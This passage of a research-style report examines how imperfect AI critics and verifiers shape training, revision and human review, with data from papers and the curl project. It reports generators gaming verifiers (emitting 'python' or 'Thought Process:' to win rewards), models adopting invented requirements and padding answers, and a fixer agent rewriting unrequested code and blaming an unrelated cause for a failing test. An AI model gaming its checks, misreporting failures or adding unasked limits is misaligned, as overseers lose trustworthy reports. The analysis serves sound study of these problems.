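To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with software tests and then reversed some verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

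| Right programs rejected (false alarms) | Wrong programs accepted (misses) | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The last row shows a collapse even though its error rates barely differ from those in the row above. The third row is just as relevant to critics that object too readily, because its verifier rejected 70% of correct programs and still improved the generator.

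### Why the last errors take longest

False alarms matter more as the generator gets better. Suppose nearly all of its answers are sound and the verifier never raises a false alarm. Almost every reward is then 1, so the standard deviation σ is tiny, and dividing by it gives the rare rejected answer a very large negative advantage. If the verifier also gives many sound answers a reward of 0, σ stays large, and a flawed answer gets the same, less negative advantage as the sound answers rejected by mistake.

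For small p, σ settles at $\sqrt{F(1-F)}$ if F is above zero, and shrinks like $\sqrt{Jp}$ if F is zero. Putting these into the equation for dp/dt and solving it gives the flawed share after a long time t:

$$p \approx \frac{\sqrt{F(1-F)}}{\eta J}\cdot\frac{1}{t} \;\;(F > 0), \qquad p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J}\cdot\frac{1}{t^2} \;\;(F = 0)$$

In this late stage, cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth takes 100 times as many steps if there are false alarms and 10 times as many if there are none. Misses don't change these multiples, because when the generator rarely makes errors, the verifier has few to miss.

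For the example critic with d' = 2, lowering c from 0 to −1 reduces J from 0.68 to 0.48. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training time is proportional to 1/J, so the generator would need about 1.5 times as many steps at c = 0 as it would with a perfect verifier, and about 2.1 times as many at c = −1. The exact slowdown depends on how good the generator already is. The next table shows the advantage gap between sound and flawed answers, first for very large groups and then for groups of eight, where the formula J/σ is only approximate.

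| Flawed answers | Large groups, c = 0 | Large groups, c = −1 | Groups of eight, c = 0 | Groups of eight, c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.63 | 1.86 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.63 | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0.89 |

When 90% of answers are flawed and groups are very large, the critic that objects more readily provides slightly more training signal, because the few answers it accepts stand out. It loses this advantage in groups of eight, because it often rejects all eight answers. When only 10% of answers are flawed, it provides about 40% less signal at either group size. A threshold that does little harm early in training can therefore do much more later.

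### Whether false alarms or misses cost more

J weights the two errors equally, but in Rad and colleagues' experiment the runs with false alarms did better than the runs with misses (16.0% against 14.6%). This result is evidence against their analysis of the late stage, which predicts that training finishes faster without false alarms, although they take it as support.

The formula for the gap explains the result better. These generators solved only 13 to 21% of the problems, so they were nowhere near the late stage. If 87% of answers are wrong and groups have eight answers, the gap between right and wrong ones is 0.75 with the false alarms and 0.60 with the misses. For a given J, false alarms are the cheaper error while most answers are wrong, and misses are the cheaper one once most are right. (The difference of 1.4 points is also small for averages of five runs.)

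Results from another task are mixed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and reversed verdicts at random in some runs.

| Verifier | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 89.7% | 84.0% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers | 80.0% | 84.1% |
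| Accepts 50% of wrong answers | 87.4% | 82.2% |

For OLMo, rejecting half of the right answers was clearly worse than accepting half of the wrong ones, as the formula suggests for a generator whose answers end up mostly right. For Qwen, rejecting half of the right answers was slightly better. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also varied the two error rates separately, but they warn that their design can't show which error is worse in general.

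### Slower learning or a worse result

If J is positive, the equation implies that noise changes only how long training takes, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". This result holds only if training can go on for as long as necessary. Their own runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

It also fails when training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving far from the original model. The generator stops improving when the reward's pull equals the penalty's pull back towards the original model. A lower J weakens the reward's pull, so the generator stops with more errors left, and extra steps don't help. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that corrupted rewards lead to a strictly worse final model in their setting. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points in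 those experiments, which combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes. Part of that drop may have occurred because the researchers left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

J also doesn't measure which verdicts are wrong together. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed 10% of verdicts in different patterns, all with a J of 0.8. When they reversed every verdict in a randomly chosen tenth of the groups, the model's final score was 0.883, practically the same as the 0.884 without noise. Reversing all of a group's verdicts exactly reverses its advantages, so on average 80% of the correct push remains. When they instead reversed a tenth of the verdicts on individual answers, the score was 0.863, though that figure comes from only two runs.

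Gupta and Joshi's survey contains several results that J doesn't predict:

- Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B coped with 40%, reaching 72.0% on a mathematics test instead of 75.9%.
- Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a generator worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. If half of the answers were right, 81% accuracy would mean a J of about 0.62, well inside the range where the generator should learn.
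- Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same mathematics test from completely random rewards, and 29.1 from correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had memorised test problems.

The last result calls for caution about this literature, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model. J is a useful first check on a verifier. A negative value is a clear warning, but a positive value doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

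### Wrongful rejections by a real checker

Real false alarms have causes, unlike verdicts reversed at random for convenience. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a widely used program that compares mathematical answers with an answer key. Of about 226,000 answers the program rejected, 38.5% were right. It most often rejected these because the answer or the key contained ordinary words or an unexpected format.

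During training, the program wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers. Early on, it rejected all eight attempts on 50% of the problems, but all eight were actually wrong on only 35%. The generator had therefore solved about three in ten of the problems on which every attempt was rejected, and it got no reward for doing so.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small model to re-examine each rejection and restore the reward if the answer was right. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's final average score on four tests from 51.82 to 54.46. Nearly all of the gain came from one test of problems with hard-to-verify answers, where the score rose from 58.64 to 68.68. The other three scores changed by 1.0, −1.2 and 0.8 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by a similar amount on average (57.17 to 59.97), but more of its gain came from the other three tests.

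This is good evidence that real false alarms can lower a generator's final score as well as slow its training. It probably overstates the effect in ordinary training, because Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the checker was known to make this mistake. The damage was also concentrated on the kind of answer the checker couldn't read, so a test of only plain numerical answers would have missed most of it.

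### Objecting to the same harmless feature every time

Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on something in the problem or the answer. A generator can learn to avoid systematic false alarms but not random ones.

Suppose a verifier rejects every answer that ends in a full stop, as some of the mathematics checkers Xin audited did. In a group of correct answers, those without a full stop get a positive advantage and those with one get a negative advantage. The generator drops the full stop within a few updates. The verifier then rejects almost none of its correct answers, and ordinary learning resumes.

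In the arithmetic experiments, when the verifier rejected every answer containing the marker that opens a displayed formula, both models stopped using it and then caught up. OLMo reached 93.0% and Qwen 85.2%, almost the same as with an error-free verifier. When the verifier instead required the marker, Qwen again lost almost nothing, but OLMo reached only 84.6%.

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

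These false alarms barely reduced accuracy, but they made the answers worse for users who wanted English. The same process could teach the generator to follow other requirements that the critic invented. If a critic always rejects functions that don't check the types of their inputs, the generator will learn to add type checks to every function, even in a short script that averages a list of numbers. The reward rises as this happens, just as it does when the code improves. An audit of the critic at the end of training would find few false alarms, because the generator would no longer write code that triggers them.

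Systematic misses can do far more damage, since the generator learns to produce whatever triggers them. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any answer containing the word "Certainly", Qwen's accuracy stopped at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing imitation Python code followed by a made-up output. The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the result. Accepting answers slightly above or below the right one held accuracy back. Accepting only those on one side was worse, especially for OLMo, even though the verifier initially made fewer errors.

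### When every answer is rejected

A generator can learn to avoid a false alarm only if some of its answers don't trigger it. If the verifier rejects all eight answers to a problem, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that problem. If the verifier rejected every answer in one subject, such as proof by induction, the generator would learn nothing from problems in that subject, however long training lasted.

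Complete rejection is more likely on hard problems because right answers are scarcer there and false alarms are often more common. As noted earlier, a verifier in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The verifiers in these experiments had no answer key and tended to solve the problem themselves, then compare results. On hard problems, their own solutions were often wrong, and the verifier's reasoning contained such a mistake in 39.1% of false alarms.

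If a generator solves a hard problem 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer 57% of the time. A verifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% accepts a right answer in nearly all of those groups. With a rate of 49.0%, it accepts one in only 34% of all groups. In the rest, the generator learns nothing or, if the verifier accepts a wrong answer, learns the wrong thing.

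A critic can have a negative J on hard problems even when its overall J is well above zero. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, and equals (1 + J)/2. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 0.65 as the verifiers got more capable, so J was about 0.3. On hard problems of reasoning in ordinary language, it was below 0.5, so J was negative. By Rad and colleagues' equation, training on those verdicts would make the generator worse at the problems it most needs to learn.

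Zhou and colleagues didn't train a generator on these verdicts. Their strongest verifier was GPT-4o, so today's critics would find many of the same problems easy. The mechanism should still apply to problems that are hard for the critic in use. Developers train generators on problems near the limit of a generator's ability, so a critic of similar ability will often be near its own limit too.

### OpenAI's case for over-sensitive training checks

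Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI accept over-sensitive checks in training, where their priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. But they warn that a generator trained too hard to pass such checks may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs" that frustrate users. They report no experiment to support either statement.

The evidence on misses is the best argument for their position. A false alarm usually reduces learning somewhat, while a miss that the generator can trigger may ruin it. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept any answer that began with a phrase that sounded like reasoning. After training on its verdicts, 94% of the generator's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". For the example critic, lowering c from 0 to −1 cuts misses from 16% of flawed answers to 2%. That may justify the lower J if the generator would otherwise find and exploit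 those misses.

A verifier can prevent this without catching every case. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error and learned almost normally. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. But a lower threshold helps only if it makes the critic object to the trick, and a phrase that reliably convinces the critic may keep working at any practical threshold.

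Trębacz and colleagues point out that training checks can also use extra information about the task, instead of relying on guesses about what the developer wanted. This should prevent many invented requirements and is a reason to expect a higher d' from training checks, but it doesn't show that a low threshold is harmless.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on the training method. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* describes a method that trains a model only on rejections and treats accepted answers as unlabeled. It suits verifiers that miss many errors but are nearly always right when they object. In one test, a model checking its own family's mathematics caught 9 to 13% of wrong answers, but 96 to 97% of its rejections were correct. Across five tests, the negative-only method solved 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts, against 48.9% for GRPO, with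 similar results for a larger model. The same method could do great harm with an over-sensitive critic. If 10% of answers are flawed, about 82% of the rejections by the example critic at c = −1 are false alarms.

These results support OpenAI's position when most answers are still wrong, false alarms are scattered, and a miss would be easy to exploit. They count against it when the generator is already good or when false alarms fall mainly on hard problems. Accuracy alone can't settle the question, because a generator that learns to avoid a critic's habitual objections may stay accurate but lose something users value.

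### Evidence for padding, lost variety and hedging

OLMo's repeated English words are a direct example of a generator padding its answers to escape a false objection. Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case, in which models learned to append the answer box that a mathematics checker looks for. These results show that generators respond to false alarms by making superficial changes to their answers. But the rule against English was deliberately absurd, so OLMo's response to it is weak evidence of how much padding an ordinary nitpicking critic would cause.

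Rad and colleagues' theory implies that GRPO reduces the variety of correct methods a generator uses, even with a perfect verifier. If a problem has several correct methods, the one the generator uses most often at the start gradually displaces the others. Random false alarms slow this process along with the rest of learning. A critic that always objects to one correct method should remove that method much faster.

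Egashira and colleagues counted how many problems each model solved on a single attempt and how many it solved at least once in 16 attempts, which gives a rough check on variety. A model that has lost variety tends to repeat its mistakes, so it gains less from the extra attempts. Qwen gained 5.4 points after training with an error-free verifier, 5.3 after training with 50% random false alarms, and 3.6 after training with a verifier that always rejected the formula marker. For OLMo, the three gains were 2.7, 7.0 and 2.2. Consistent objections may therefore have reduced variety slightly, but the differences are small, and problems with one right answer leave little room for variety.

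**Hedging.** There seems to be no direct evidence that false objections teach a model to hedge. Gupta and Joshi compare training outcomes across 16 studies, but the key results they list concern accuracy, collapse and the exploitation of errors, not caution or needless caveats. The nearest finding is that training on uncorrected verifier errors can damage abilities outside the task. In one case, a small Llama model's score on a science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after it trained on mathematics. But the errors in that study included misses as well as false alarms, and a lower science score isn't a sign of hedging. A proper test would train two copies of one generator, each with a different critic. Both critics would catch the same serious flaws, but only one would also object to trivial ones. The test would then compare how many caveats and unrequested checks the two models' answers contain,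 and how long the answers are.

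## What false objections do to revisions and to human reviewers

A single false alarm rarely matters much in training, but it can matter more when a generator revises a program or a person reads a review, because each acts on one objection at a time.

The generator could respond in several ways to the false report that the averaging function crashes on an empty list. It might leave the code alone and cite the `if` line that prevents the crash. It might add a second check that only clutters the code. Or it might make the function raise an error for empty lists, as many programming libraries do, so that it no longer returns 0 as the user asked. A false objection damages the work only when the generator acts on it and the change breaks something.

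### When revision gains more than it loses

Revision raises accuracy if it repairs more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. As before, p is the share of answers that are wrong, and H and F are the critic's hit and false-alarm rates. Let s be the chance that an objection to a wrong answer leads to a repair, and b the chance that an objection to a right answer leads the generator to break it. If the generator changes nothing when the critic approves, then

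$$\text{change in accuracy} = pHs - (1-p)Fb$$

This is positive when

$$\frac{pH}{(1-p)F} > \frac{b}{s}$$

The left side is the number of correct objections for each false one, so the condition depends on the critic's precision and on how well the generator handles objections. If the generator repairs half of the wrong answers that the critic objects to and breaks a tenth of the right ones, b/s is 1/5, and revision increases the number of correct answers as long as more than one objection in six is correct.

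The table shows the resulting net change in right answers per 1,000 for the example critic with d' = 2.

| Wrong answers at the start | c = 1 | c = 0 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +73 | +115 | +112 |
| 5% | +10 | +6 | −23 |
| 1% | 0 | −12 | −45 |

The critic helps a weak generator at all three thresholds. At c = 0, it does more harm than good with a strong generator, because there are few errors left to find and many correct answers that revision could make wrong.

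Real models can lose accuracy when they revise their answers. Xu and colleagues, who developed the ReCrit training method, also tested Alibaba's Qwen3-max without that training. After receiving feedback that didn't reveal the answers to a set of biology questions, the model corrected 4.65% of its answers and changed 6.98% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. These percentages correspond to 8 corrections and 12 new errors among 172 questions, so the loss could be due to chance. On chemistry and earth science questions, its corrections slightly outnumbered its new errors.

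A final accuracy figure doesn't show how many wrong answers revision fixed and how many right answers it broke, which is why Xi and colleagues reported the two separately for their Critique-RL critics.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

Early work on revision gave conflicting results. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output, and reported large improvements on several tasks. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-correction made reasoning worse. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school mathematics problems without outside help, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

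Those models are long out of date. Researchers have since trained models specifically to criticise and revise, and coding agents can now check a revision by running it. Researchers have also measured which kinds of feedback cause false flips, in which a model abandons a correct answer.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested six models on questions about cause and effect in which the tempting wrong answer comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause. Chang and Geng took 20 correct answers from each model and asked it, "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 abandoned four of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo abandoned one, and the other four models abandoned none. These samples are too small for precise rates. Four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%, and none with a rate as high as 14%.

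A later experiment tested each kind of feedback on about 49 right answers. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The last column uses the formula above and assumes that every answer gets the feedback and that 12.5% are wrong at the start, the model's error rate on the full set of questions.

| Feedback | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
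| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | about +1 point |
| A statement that the answer was incorrect | 81.8% | 30.6% | about −17 points |
| A critique of the reasoning, without that statement | 55.9% | 0% | about +7 points |
| The critique and the statement together | 84.7% | 10.2% | about +2 points |

The flat statement repaired far more wrong answers than the critique alone, but it would still have lowered accuracy, because right answers were seven times as common as wrong ones. This is a good reason for a critic to describe a possible problem and leave the verdict to the generator. However, Chang and Geng didn't report how many of the critiques of right answers contained a false objection. If most of them contained little criticism, the 0% is weaker evidence of how the model handles bad criticism.

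GPT-5.2 also changed about 30% of its right answers to wrong ones when told they were incorrect. It changed none when asked "Are you sure?", though the same question had led it to change 20% in the first test. Chang and Geng had taken that 20% as a sign that stronger models are more easily talked out of right answers, and the later result doesn't support this. But GPT-5.2's initial error rate jumped from 3.7% to about 99% between the two tests. Chang and Geng suspect that the model behind the service had changed, and advise against comparing rates across the tests.

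When retested on GPT-4 Turbo, Self-Refine repaired 14.8% of wrong answers and broke 2.0% of right ones. If 12% of the initial answers are wrong, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel.

### A weaker fixer and code that already worked

Coding agents write and change code rather than just pick an answer, so an objection gives them more chances to break something. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes a pipeline that the company tested in April on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects. One agent wrote the code, a second reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, acted on the review. The fixer had no memory of the first agent's work and couldn't see the benchmark's tests.

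On average, review and fixing made no statistically significant difference to the score, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change. Some reviews still helped, but the tests measured only part of the code's quality. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a program repeated its setup work every time someone asked for its version. The fixer corrected this, but no test covered it. In another, the original code passed 22 of 23 tests, and all four versions of the fixer used the review to pass the last one.

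To study the harm, Imbue had an open-source reviewer called Vet examine 15 solutions that already passed every test. Vet raised issues with eight. For six of these it asked for more tests, and for the other two it pointed out real problems or possible edge cases. After the fixer acted on the reviews, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed. One failure is too few to estimate a rate, but most of Vet's issues were reasonable, so invented flaws weren't the main problem here. As with overdiagnosis, acting on a real but minor finding can cause damage.

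In one example, Claude Opus had correctly repaired how a web browser reads colours. Vet pointed out that the change had no tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model acting as the fixer, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which nobody had asked for. A test then failed. Sonnet attributed the failure to an unrelated problem and submitted the code.

Imbue calls this overreach, and found that longer reviews made it worse. Across 64 trials, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines with the full review and 19 with only a summary. For Opus, the averages were 11 and 9. In the worst case, the full review led Sonnet to restructure eight files, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 of 17 to 8. With the summary, Sonnet addressed the same three complaints by changing four lines and broke nothing.

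A small change to the fixer's instructions prevented the worst failures. The original prompt told it to fix the issues identified, while the revised versions told it to act only when confident, or to skip anything it couldn't fix safely. The exact wording mattered little as long as the fixer could leave an issue alone. In the notation above, allowing it to skip issues lowers b. This may also lower s, since a fixer that can skip hard problems will leave some real ones unsolved. Imbue recommends that people look at whatever it skips.

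### Definitions that grow and don't improve

A critic that must object in every round eventually runs out of real flaws to report. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested this with an exercise from philosophy. One person defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. Language models played both parts for 20 concepts, starting from simple definitions such as "A game is an activity done for fun."

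The first objections were often good, such as the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't having any fun but is still playing a game. Later ones were often spurious. For example, a model objected to a definition of neighbours as living in "close proximity", because a farming family's nearest neighbour may be two miles away. The human raters rejected this because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

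In the longest chains, which ran for 50 rounds with three models taking turns at random, the share of valid objections fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, but their accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The models tended to add exceptions rather than find a better general rule. Letting them see the earlier objections and repairs didn't help.

This resembles the earlier calculation in which precision falls as the generator improves, but two features of the experiment made the decline more likely. The prompt asked for a counterexample every time, so the critic had no option to approve the definition. The other model then had to revise it, whether or not the objection was sound. If either model had been able to stop the loop, it might have ended after two rounds with a short definition that was about as accurate.

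The ratings also came from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which accepted objections more readily than people did. On 60 objections that both assessed, five people with philosophical training accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 individual disagreements, Opus accepted an objection that the person rejected. The true share of valid objections is therefore probably lower than reported. People often disagreed with one another too, so some objections had no clear right verdict. Still, the results suggest that a second model checking objections may let too many through.

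### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

A person who uses a critic must decide whether to act when it objects and whether to relax when it doesn't. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished these decisions in work on alarms in the early 2000s. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert suggests, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing while there is no alert. A developer complies by changing code because an AI reviewer objected, and relies on the reviewer by merging code without a close look because it found nothing.

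Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alerts are correct, and reliance only on how often the absence of an alert is correct. False alarms would then reduce compliance, and misses would reduce reliance. With 5% of the work flawed and c = −1, only 9% of the example critic's objections are correct, but 99.8% of the work it approves is sound, so someone using it should doubt its objections but trust its approvals.

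In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms are worse than misses by having volunteers monitor a system while doing another task. Misses reduced only reliance (trusting the system when it raised no alarm), whereas false alarms also reduced compliance (responding when it did). A critic that objects too readily may therefore lose its main advantage, because people who have seen many false alarms also stop trusting its approvals and check everything themselves.

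Relying too much on a critic is also dangerous. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, discuss operators who fail to act because their computer gave no warning. Reducing false alarms could make this more common if people come to trust a critic that still misses serious flaws.

### Hospital alarms and air traffic control

Hospitals have the best-known problem with false alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each bed. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers examined, 88.8% were false.

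Alarm fatigue means staff respond more slowly, or stop responding, after too many alarms that need no action. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. Alarm fatigue was a common factor, but staff had also switched alarms off or set them wrongly, so the deaths can't all be attributed to false alarms.

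Video recordings give more direct evidence. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that 87% of patient alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm if they had been exposed to more of these no-action alarms in the previous two hours. The nurses with the most alarms may also have been the busiest, so fatigue isn't the only possible explanation.

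False alarms don't always make people ignore true ones or respond to them more slowly. Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for this "cry wolf" effect among air traffic controllers, who get an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Of the 495 alerts they analysed, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

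The difference probably arises because controllers were already watching the aircraft and could judge an alert at a glance, while a nurse may have to walk to another room. If so, a critic's false alarms should do least harm when people can check its objections quickly, as they can when an objection includes an input on which the program fails. This fits the experience of the contractors who worked with CriticGPT's comments and often deleted the bad ones.

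### Limits on false warnings in software

Software companies met this problem long before language models, with static analysis tools, which search code for patterns that often indicate bugs. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes the experience of selling one. When more than about 30% of its warnings were false, people began to ignore the tool. They then dismissed real bugs, especially complicated ones, as false alarms, and trusted the tool even less. A true warning that a programmer didn't understand could have the same effect as a false one.

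*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) says that a check shown during code review had to have an "effective false positive" rate below 10%. A warning counted as an effective false positive if the developer saw it and took no positive action. This definition covers nitpicks and confusing messages as well as invented flaws. It also covers correct warnings about serious bugs if the developer wrongly ignores them.

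The limit amounts to a precision above 90%, which is very demanding when flaws are rare. With 5% of the work flawed, the example critic with d' = 2 could meet it only at a c of about 2.2, where it would catch about 11% of flaws. Google's tools could meet the limit because each check looked for one narrow pattern, and the company could remove any check that failed. A general AI critic has no such list of checks to prune. (OpenAI's figures for its own code reviewer come in the next section.)

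### The curl project and AI bug reports

The open-source project curl is an unusually well-documented case from outside the large companies. Curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, used in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written regularly about the security reports the project receives, which are objections to its code. Nearly all of these reports now involve AI.

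The problem began with invented flaws. Curl had paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities since 2019. It confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received in earlier years, but less than 5% in 2025. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. Curl ended the rewards on 31 January 2026.

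Then the reports became much better and more numerous. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. In October, Stenberg reported in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring. The reports were now mostly accurate, though far too long, and the AI systems were still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability.

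A batch of reports from Anthropic shows what this looks like. On 5 November, the company's OSS-Scanner service, which looks for security flaws in important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
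| Completely wrong | 1 |

The precision of these reports is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as flaws and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. Anthropic's system was good at finding defects but labeled far too many of them as vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the first figure. The fix suggested in the last report in the table would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about, so an automatic fixer that applied it would have made curl less secure.

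AI vulnerability reports have hurt curl mainly by taking up its maintainers' time, and better reports didn't reduce the burden. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg wrote that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that good reports take longer. A maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense quickly, but has to investigate a plausible claim. If each of Anthropic's 45 reports took four hours, curl spent 180 hours on them, or 36 for each confirmed vulnerability. Some of that time also went towards fixing ordinary bugs, though many were bugs no user had ever run into.

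The flood of reports led curl to change its policy. Since 26 October, it has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity problems in public, where volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained that the main maintainers were overloaded and that he intended to reject more reports of flaws that don't hurt any users. The change spreads the work among more people but doesn't reduce the work per report.

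Curl's trust in AI reports has broadly followed their quality. In January, the project was promising to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted invented reports. By October, Stenberg objected to calling AI reports "slop" because most of them were correct. Curl also uses AI reviewers on its own code. But accuracy alone doesn't secure trust. After the November batch, in which 41 of 45 reports identified a real problem, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

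Stenberg's accounts contain no example of curl dismissing a serious flaw because of earlier false reports. He argues that the project can't ignore AI reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities and ignoring them would make its users less safe. The accounts do describe delays. On 18 November, eleven bugs from Anthropic's batch were still unfixed. A second batch of 25 low-severity findings arrived at the start of December, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 5 December 2026 that curl had postponed all work on them until after its next release. If one of them turns out to be more serious than labeled, users will have waited longer for the fix.

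Ignoring all AI reports would have done far more harm. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits engineers at the security company Aisle, who used AI tools and checked the results themselves, with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or person has found. Anthropic had also found a high-severity vulnerability before it sent the 45 reports, and Stenberg wrote in an email of 14 November 2026 that this was why curl joined the scanning programme.

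## Ways to set the threshold and to cut false alarms

Some remedies for false alarms only raise the critic's threshold for reporting a problem, so it also misses more real problems. Others make the critic better at telling real problems from false ones, usually through better evidence or training, and can reduce both errors at once.

### What a review comment is worth

Before moving a threshold, a team has to decide where it should be. For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise this value:

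$$pS - V - (1-p)D$$

Here p is the probability that the comment is correct, and S is what catching a real problem saves. V is the effort spent checking the comment, whether or not it is correct. D is the damage from a false alarm, such as a needless change.

Suppose a comment reports a serious bug that would cost 300 minutes later. Checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of harm. If the reviewer is 40% sure, the comment is worth 0.4 × 300 − 10 − 0.6 × 20, or 98 minutes, although it is probably wrong. The comment breaks even when

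$$p = \frac{V + D}{S + D} = \frac{10 + 20}{300 + 20} \approx 9\%$$

Suppose the reviewer is 99% sure of a typo in a personal notebook. Fixing it saves half a minute, reading the comment takes a minute, and a false alarm wastes another minute. The expected value of posting the comment is 0.99 × 0.5 − 1 − 0.01 × 1, or about −0.5 minutes. A comment isn't worth posting, however confident the reviewer is, if reading it takes more time than the fix would save.

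It is hard to predict how long checking a comment will take. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that it was right. If checking took an hour in the example above, the break-even probability would rise from 9% to 25%. An automatic check during training needs no human reader, which is one reason to tolerate more false alarms there.

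The formula values each comment separately, but false alarms also make people pay less attention to later comments. It also needs the probability that a comment is right, and a critic's stated confidence may be a useless estimate of that, as the restaurant study showed. A team might do better to record how often each type of comment turns out to be right.

### Instructions, temperature and cut-offs

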